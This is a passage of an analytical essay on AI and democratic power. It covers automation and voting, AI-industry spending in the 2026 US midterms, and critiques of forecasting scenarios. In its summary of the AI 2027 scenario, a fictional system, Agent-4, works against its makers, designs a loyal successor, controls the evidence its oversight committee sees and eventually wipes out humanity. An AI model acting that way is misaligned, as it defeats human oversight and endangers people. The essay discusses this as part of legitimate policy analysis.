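Ngo is right that sharing out income would not change the gap in ability. His comparison with parents is less reassuring, because children grow up and most parents love them. Feudal lords also owed duties to their peasants, who could do little when a lord ignored them. Citizens would still need a way to enforce the duties of AI systems or their owners, which is the problem liberal institutions try to solve.

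### How robots have changed votes

The most direct evidence on automation and voting supports the populist possibility. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig published a study of voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated from characteristics such as age and education what job each person would probably have had before robots spread, because a welder who lost his job to a robot might now drive a taxi and seem unaffected. They combined this estimate with how easily machines could do that job and how fast the country was installing robots.

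People more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after adjusting for their views on immigration and the effects of globalisation. This is a little surprising, because Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found in European surveys that people whose jobs are easier to automate want more redistribution, traditionally a left-wing policy. Losing work to a machine may make people want help from the state but also lose trust in the parties that usually offer it.

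Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if the use of robots had not grown in the years before. He won each state by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect on votes could have decided the result.

Office technology, by contrast, has helped to stabilise politics because many workers gained from it. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 and found that computers and software benefited those with middling or high education. These workers became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. AGI might benefit far fewer people, and it would threaten the same office workers who gained last time.

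### Concern in both parties

Americans' worries about AI don't yet follow party lines. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026) reports a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and about 10% of each were more excited than concerned. In 2026 Data for Progress polling, 61% of people under 45 viewed AI favourably, while 52% of those over 45 viewed it unfavourably. Men were also more positive than women.

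Democrats and Republicans differ more in how much they use AI. In a 2026 study based on Gallup surveys, the economists Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis found that Democrats used it at work more often, largely because the two groups differ in education and occupation. This gap could later give the parties different interests. Democrats would lose more jobs if AI replaced the people who use it most, but would gain more if it made those people more productive.

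Politicians have formed some unusual alliances. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes protests against data centres by Humans First, a conservative group whose chair was a leading figure in the Tea Party movement. Sources close to the White House said the group had no influence there. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year pause on new data centres, while progressives in her party wanted a longer one. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressives in the House of Representatives, hoped to work with libertarian Republicans against AI surveillance.

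### What AI money bought in the midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether AI companies and their investors could use money to get their preferred candidates elected. They mostly used super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Leading the Future network, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light national AI rules that override state laws. The rival Public First network wants stricter rules.

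AI money therefore supported both sides. A group in the Public First network raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to a nonprofit associated with the network on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

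NDTV Profit reports that at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races undecided at the time. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. These rates are a poor guide to influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network used the same strategy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

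Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Leading the Future's general-election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

The table shows what happened in some of the competitive races. The figures come from Stan; White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; and Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Guardrails Alliance is another group that wants stricter rules.

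| Seat | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for the Republican by groups linked to Leading the Future | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for the Republican by Leading the Future; over $1 million against him by Guardrails Alliance | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican in her primary by Leading the Future; $612,000 against her by Guardrails Alliance | Democrat |
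| Florida, 25th District | Over $300,000 for the Democrat in the primaries by Leading the Future | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against the Republican by Public First | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for the Republican in his primary by Public First | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for the Republican in his primary by Public First | Republican |

The Democrat won every race in the table that had a Democratic candidate, whichever side the AI money was on. Nebraska had none, and the Republican's main opponent there was an independent. Party therefore predicts these results much better than AI money does. White also found that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided, but most of the money on the losing side was crypto money in Ohio.

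Estimates of total spending differ because they count different kinds of spending. NDTV Profit gives $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, found from federal filings that all AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on Politico, gives $44.4 million for groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million for industry groups. The larger totals probably include state elections, transfers to other groups and advertising that named no candidate. White's figure is the best guide to what the groups spent on congressional races.

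By her count, $50.2 million of the $79 million helped Democrats. A large part of that went to a single primary in which all the leading candidates were Democrats, so the figure doesn't mean that the industry preferred Democrats.

### The primary that changed the industry's tactics

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. All the groups supporting him spent a total of $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

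Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, its main target, but its opponents outspent it, so the result doesn't show that money decided the race. It also didn't get a friendlier congressman, since Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and promised to pursue the same AI policies as Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began, and that a backlash against them nearly won him the seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

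The industry's record in other primaries was better. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won and one had lost, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Many were already favourites, but money may matter more in primaries than in general elections, because primary voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries for this reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Persuasion experiments found larger effects when people knew less about a choice.

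Candidates who accepted help from Leading the Future didn't always support its policies. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

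Elon Musk spent far more than either network and did worse. He gave $486 million, mostly to help Republicans (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*, 2026). Only 2 of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. At least $215 million went to support Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, and Paxton got just under 43% of the vote. Musk's spending was not mainly about AI policy, but it shows that an AI company's owner can outspend everyone else and still see most of his candidates lose.

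The election is therefore some evidence against the idea in Acemoglu and Robinson's model that wealthy owners can overcome voters simply by spending money. But voters can't punish lobbying or bribery they don't know about, and $79 million is only about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it first sold shares to the public.

### An ordinary landslide or a new division

Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana House runoffs due on 12 December.

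Ordinary party politics can explain most of this. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. Voters were unhappy about prices and the war with Iran. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reported exit polls in which people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Even AI groups often campaigned on familiar themes. Fortune (2026) found that ads by AI and crypto groups in Illinois primaries rarely mentioned either industry and instead promised to fight Trump.

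There is also evidence of a new division over AI. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Exit polling found that 56% considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Ynet reports that Democrats broadcast 659 advertisements mentioning data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. According to Stan, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

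One election can't separate these explanations, because Democrats ran against high prices, Trump and technology companies at the same time. The 56% also combines people with different reasons. Some may fear that AI will cause human extinction, while others may blame a local data centre for their electricity bills, which is partly a worry about prices. Others may have already decided to vote Democratic before agreeing that AI was a reason.

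A better test would compare similar districts with and without a planned data centre. If Democrats gained 10 points in districts with one and 8 points in districts without, the data centres might explain the 2-point difference. The ballot measures are more direct evidence, because people voted on data centres without having to choose a party. But residents are most likely to organise such votes where a project is already unpopular.

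Even a strong new issue may end up dividing people along the old left-right lines. In 1970 the Senate passed the Clean Air Act 73 to 0 and a Republican president signed it, yet the environment later became one of the issues that most divided the parties. Something similar could happen with AI. Casar says the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires", which frames AI as a conflict between workers and owners. If Republicans respond by defending the companies, AI would strengthen left-right politics instead of replacing it.

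### What the new Congress plans to do

Miller and colleagues report that Casar wants AI to be a top priority and that Senator Ed Markey promises to send technology companies a great many subpoenas. These are statements of intent, not yet bills. The Democrats' plan for their first 100 days includes early votes on health care and a large programme of investigations into Trump's administration.

Investigations need only a majority, but laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Overriding a Trump veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives. Leading the Future can lose many contested races and still get much of what it wants, because its allies need only 41 senators to block most bills. Since a bill would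 need votes from both parties to pass, its passage would be better evidence of a new division than the election was.

### South Korea and Japan

Fear of AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 50% of Americans but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI. During South Korea's presidential election that June, the main candidates of the left and the right both promised huge investments in it. The winner, Lee Jae-myung of the centre-left Democratic Party, proposed 100 trillion won, or about $70 billion. The established parties competed over who could develop AI faster, and hardly anyone campaigned to stop it.

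In Japan, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded the party Team Mirai in 2025. It wants the government to use more AI and avoids calling itself left or right. It won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026, when the conservative Liberal Democratic Party won a large majority. Proportional representation let Team Mirai win its seats with a small share of the vote. Small parties have no such route in American elections, so a political split over AI is more likely to appear there first within the two main parties.

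## Scenarios and forecasts of who ends up in power

Residents who voted on data centres in November 2026 knew what they were deciding and had months to think about it. By contrast, in most written scenarios of an intelligence explosion, a few people make the important decisions in private, sometimes within days. The writers have to decide who gives each order and who could have stopped it, though their scenarios can't establish what will happen.

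### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its fourth chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the government much as Boeing does, rather than be formally nationalised. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

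Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would be the world's most powerful weapon, and that a company head who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government. He argued that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the AI companies' safeguards failed the first time they were tested. He was probably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back within days.

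At the end of this scenario, the government can overrule the companies, and the president heads the chain of command. Voters can still replace the president if the armed forces accept the result. But Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If AI took over the generals' work too, the project would remove one of the restraints he relied on.

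Voters would lose influence when the work moved to the secret site, unless their representatives could find out what happened there. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials, and that allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea should join it and help check how America used its power. But he admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks would operate.

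A president might not need a new law to start such a project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could take all the advanced chips, which would in effect ban anyone else from training a leading model. Harry Truman lost the 1952 court case over his seizure of the steel mills because he couldn't point to a law that authorised it, but a president who took the chips would claim that the Act did.

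The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checks his predictions against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions he predicted, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The project could still happen by his deadline of 2028. Even so, his record suggests that skill at forecasting AI does not always extend to politics.

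Governments may be able to protect military technology without taking over an industry. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that much of the supply chain for American bombers and submarines is private and open, although their designs are secret. This argument is stronger if AGI turns out to be many products with different uses than if a single system can do everything, because any customer of that system would have access to a weapon.

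### A committee of ten

The nonprofit AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to automate its research. By September 2027, the company's newest system, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

In October a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by amending OpenBrain's defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes to slow down.

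The contract amendment is the step that takes power from voters, because it creates a committee that nobody elects and Congress doesn't vote on. The next presidential election is thirteen months away, and at its September pace, Agent-4 would make more than fifty years' worth of progress by then. Most Americans favour talks with China about a pause, but the president agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that he shouldn't stop while he is winning.

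In AI 2027, if the committee votes to continue, it soon loses control. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 and controls what evidence the committee sees, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. If the committee votes to slow down, it gets AI it can trust. The country still holds its 2028 election, but the committee has become more powerful than any ordinary part of the government. AI 2027 says this ending is not a recommendation.

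The vote is the most dramatic decision in the story, but some of the less dramatic ones might be easier to change in real life. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British learn nothing about the models it uses internally. A promise that covered internal use would have closed this gap. OpenBrain also dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety campaigners, for fear that they might leak information, and a law protecting whistleblowers could make that harder. Scenarios are useful for finding decision points like these, which would not appear in a model of national income.

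By July 2026 the group was recommending a much slower path. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Americans would elect a president three times before then, so voters could at least remove a government that was handling the transition badly.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

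*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways to lose a free society. It starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, which argues that freedom needs a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a society organised enough to control that state. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan".

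Liberty survives in a corridor between the power of the state and the power of groups in society. The corridor is narrow because both sides keep trying to gain power, and a new technology may help one more than the other. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work made democracy more likely because it made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress.

AGI could make the state too strong by making laws easier to enforce. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and police officers usually let them. An AGI watching every camera could punish every such offence. Bullock and colleagues think strict enforcement might help by exposing bad laws and putting pressure on legislatures to change them. But Forethought warns that a government could also leave the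 laws in place and use them only against its critics.

Thousands of officials in public agencies now use their own judgement to decide who gets a permit or a benefit. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to take over most of that work, leaving people to supervise it. Unless agencies deliberately spread control, the few people who run the central system would make those decisions instead.

AGI could also make the state too weak if companies and private groups adopted it faster than the government did. They could use it to create false identities and financial structures that no tax inspector could understand. Billions of AI agents might do so much business that regulators lost track of it.

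These pressures don't necessarily cancel out. A government might be able to identify every protester but not work out how much tax a large AI company owes, which would make it too strong relative to its citizens and too weak relative to the company. The corridor image obscures this because it treats the state's strength as a single quantity.

Bullock and colleagues also describe ways AGI could help democracy. The American tax authority audits many low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because simple software can check their returns. A better system could check the complicated returns of the rich. Citizens might also use "digital twins", AI models of themselves, to give the government their views on far more questions than they have time to study.

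Even if twins represented their owners correctly 99% of the time, their errors could change the result of a close vote. If 51% of citizens favour a proposal, and 1% of all the twins wrongly vote against it, the result is a tie. Anyone who could tamper with a few twins might then be able to decide the outcome.

To keep the state within the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, AI whose decisions people can inspect, and human officials who remain responsible for important choices. Most of these measures depend on a government's willingness to limit itself. *Liberty by Design*, a self-published book, argues that new laws could not restrain an executive with superintelligence unless the bodies overseeing the executive also had AI.

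### Decisions that can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years, while people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore disagree with the many people who think the main task is to make superintelligence share human aims, on the grounds that it could then solve all our other problems.

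Some decisions have to be made before superintelligence arrives, because a small group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. That group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Other decisions take too long to make during an intelligence explosion. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and finding a new chief executive can take months. The people in charge when the explosion begins would therefore probably still be in charge when it ends. This makes the last election beforehand unusually important, although voters might not know at the time that it was the last.

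MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people are most willing to share power before they know who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and each would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources than a 20% chance of all of them. If each values resources at the square root of its percentage share, the guarantee is worth about 4.5 and the gamble is worth 2. Both would gain from agreeing to share before the race is decided, but the winner would have no reason to agree afterward.

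The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will have more reason to resist a rule against such a takeover.

This explains why rivals would sign an agreement, but not why the winner would keep it. The elites Acemoglu and Robinson describe face the same problem when they promise to keep paying citizens after the protests end. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might one day enforce treaties, but that technology could come too late. Their proposal to spread data centres and chip factories across democratic countries looks more practical, because a winner that still needed its partners' chips would have a reason to keep its promises.

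### Voters, courts and other countries

The table compares the endings in which people keep control of the AI.

| Scenario | Who has the final say | Step that takes power from voters |
|---|---|---|
| Government project | The president | Development moves to a secret site |
| Oversight Committee that slows down | About ten officials and executives | The White House amends a contract |
| State that is too strong | Whoever runs the agencies' AI | Officials hand their judgement to a central system |
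| State that is too weak | Private groups with their own AI | AI spreads faster outside the government than inside it |

Voters play little part in these accounts. Aschenbrenner mentions Congress but doesn't discuss what an election campaign about the project would be like. In *AI 2027*, the public dislikes OpenBrain from the start, and only 25% approve of it in July 2027, but this disapproval never forces a decision. Real politicians have already reacted more strongly. New York, for example, paused new data centres when AI was still far from taking most people's jobs.

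Courts are also almost absent from *AI 2027*. No judge rules on anything between May and December 2027, although rival companies, dismissed employees or members of Congress could all have sued. The omission may be realistic if events move fast enough. The Supreme Court took about eight weeks to end Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and the scenario's AI, Agent-4, would make eight years' worth of AI progress in that time. But a judge can issue a temporary order within days, and the scenario would be more useful if it showed what happened when the president received one.

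*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* give other countries larger roles, but mainly as America's rivals or partners. Neither examines how Brazilian or Nigerian voters would influence an AI that another country controls. Bullock and colleagues focus on the balance within a country, so they say little about a free society that keeps that balance at home but depends on foreign AI.

Detailed scenarios also tend to seem more likely than they are, because detail makes them easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance. The scenario can still be right about one important step.

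Scenarios can also affect the events they describe. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner makes a dangerous race more likely by presenting AI as a national security contest. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. A politician who reads such a story might try to stop a secret committee from forming, or might set one up before a rival does. Either response would make it hard to judge afterwards whether the forecast was good.

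### What experts and forecasters say

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted, how much concern several possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about AI worsening economic inequality by mostly benefiting certain people.

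These answers measure how concerned researchers are, not how likely they think each outcome is. Someone might think a permanent dictatorship very unlikely but still find it extremely worrying. The question about authoritarian rulers also covers governments that are already dictatorships, so it doesn't show how many researchers expect a democracy to fall. AI researchers also aren't necessarily experts on coups or constitutions.

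Some individuals have given probabilities, but for such different events that averaging them would be meaningless. Davidson's rough 10% was for a coup in the United States, and Caplan's 5% was for a long-lasting totalitarian world government. An anonymous forum post from 2026 puts the chance of stable autocracy, or something equivalent, at 55–65% within twenty years. The post defines this as ten or fewer organisations controlling more than 60% of the world's economic power in a way that democracy can't reverse.

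Nobody can check such estimates against past cases. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days can count how many were wet, but one who gives AI autocracy a 60% chance gets only one result, which would be compatible with almost any estimate.

### A simulation that predicts autocracy

Unusually, the anonymous post supports its estimate with a simulation. The forum's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against AI-written text, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the argument wrong. In the simulation, AI companies gain power as they improve their models and replace workers. Unemployment makes the public aware of the problem after about a year and a half, and new laws follow about two and a half years later. Meanwhile, the companies lobby to weaken those laws.

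The timing depends largely on how fast people lose their jobs. The companies reach 60% of power in about 2031 if jobs disappear quickly, and in about 2041 under the slowest of the three assumptions. The 60% threshold is the writer's own choice.

In the simulation, lobbying largely determines whether democracy can respond. The strength of new laws is multiplied by the share that lobbying leaves intact. If laws have 80% of their full strength and companies neutralise 90% of that, the public response is 8%. If companies neutralise half, it is 40%. Changing the assumption about lobbying can therefore make democracy look helpless or fairly robust, even if AI improves at the same speed.

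The evidence for strong lobbying is weak. According to the post, OpenAI's lobbying spending rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2024, but from a very low base to about $1.8 million. At that growth rate, it would reach about $30 billion in 2029, which is hard to believe. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, as the 2026 midterms suggested.

The post's probabilities also add up to 105–115%, which is impossible if the outcomes are mutually exclusive. Besides the 55–65% for stable autocracy, it gives 15% to competing autocracies, 10% to a sudden rise in public awareness, 10% to physical limits on AI and 15% to successful early reform.

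The writer admits that the simulation treats the AI companies as a fairly united group, leaves out limits on energy, and doesn't fully account for competition between the United States and China. Rivalry between companies could matter as much, since a company that wants to weaken a competitor may support a law that restrains them both. The simulation gives about 2027 as the last date for effective action, but the writer would not be surprised if its dates were wrong by three to five years. The chance to act could therefore have passed before the post appeared, or could last until 2032.
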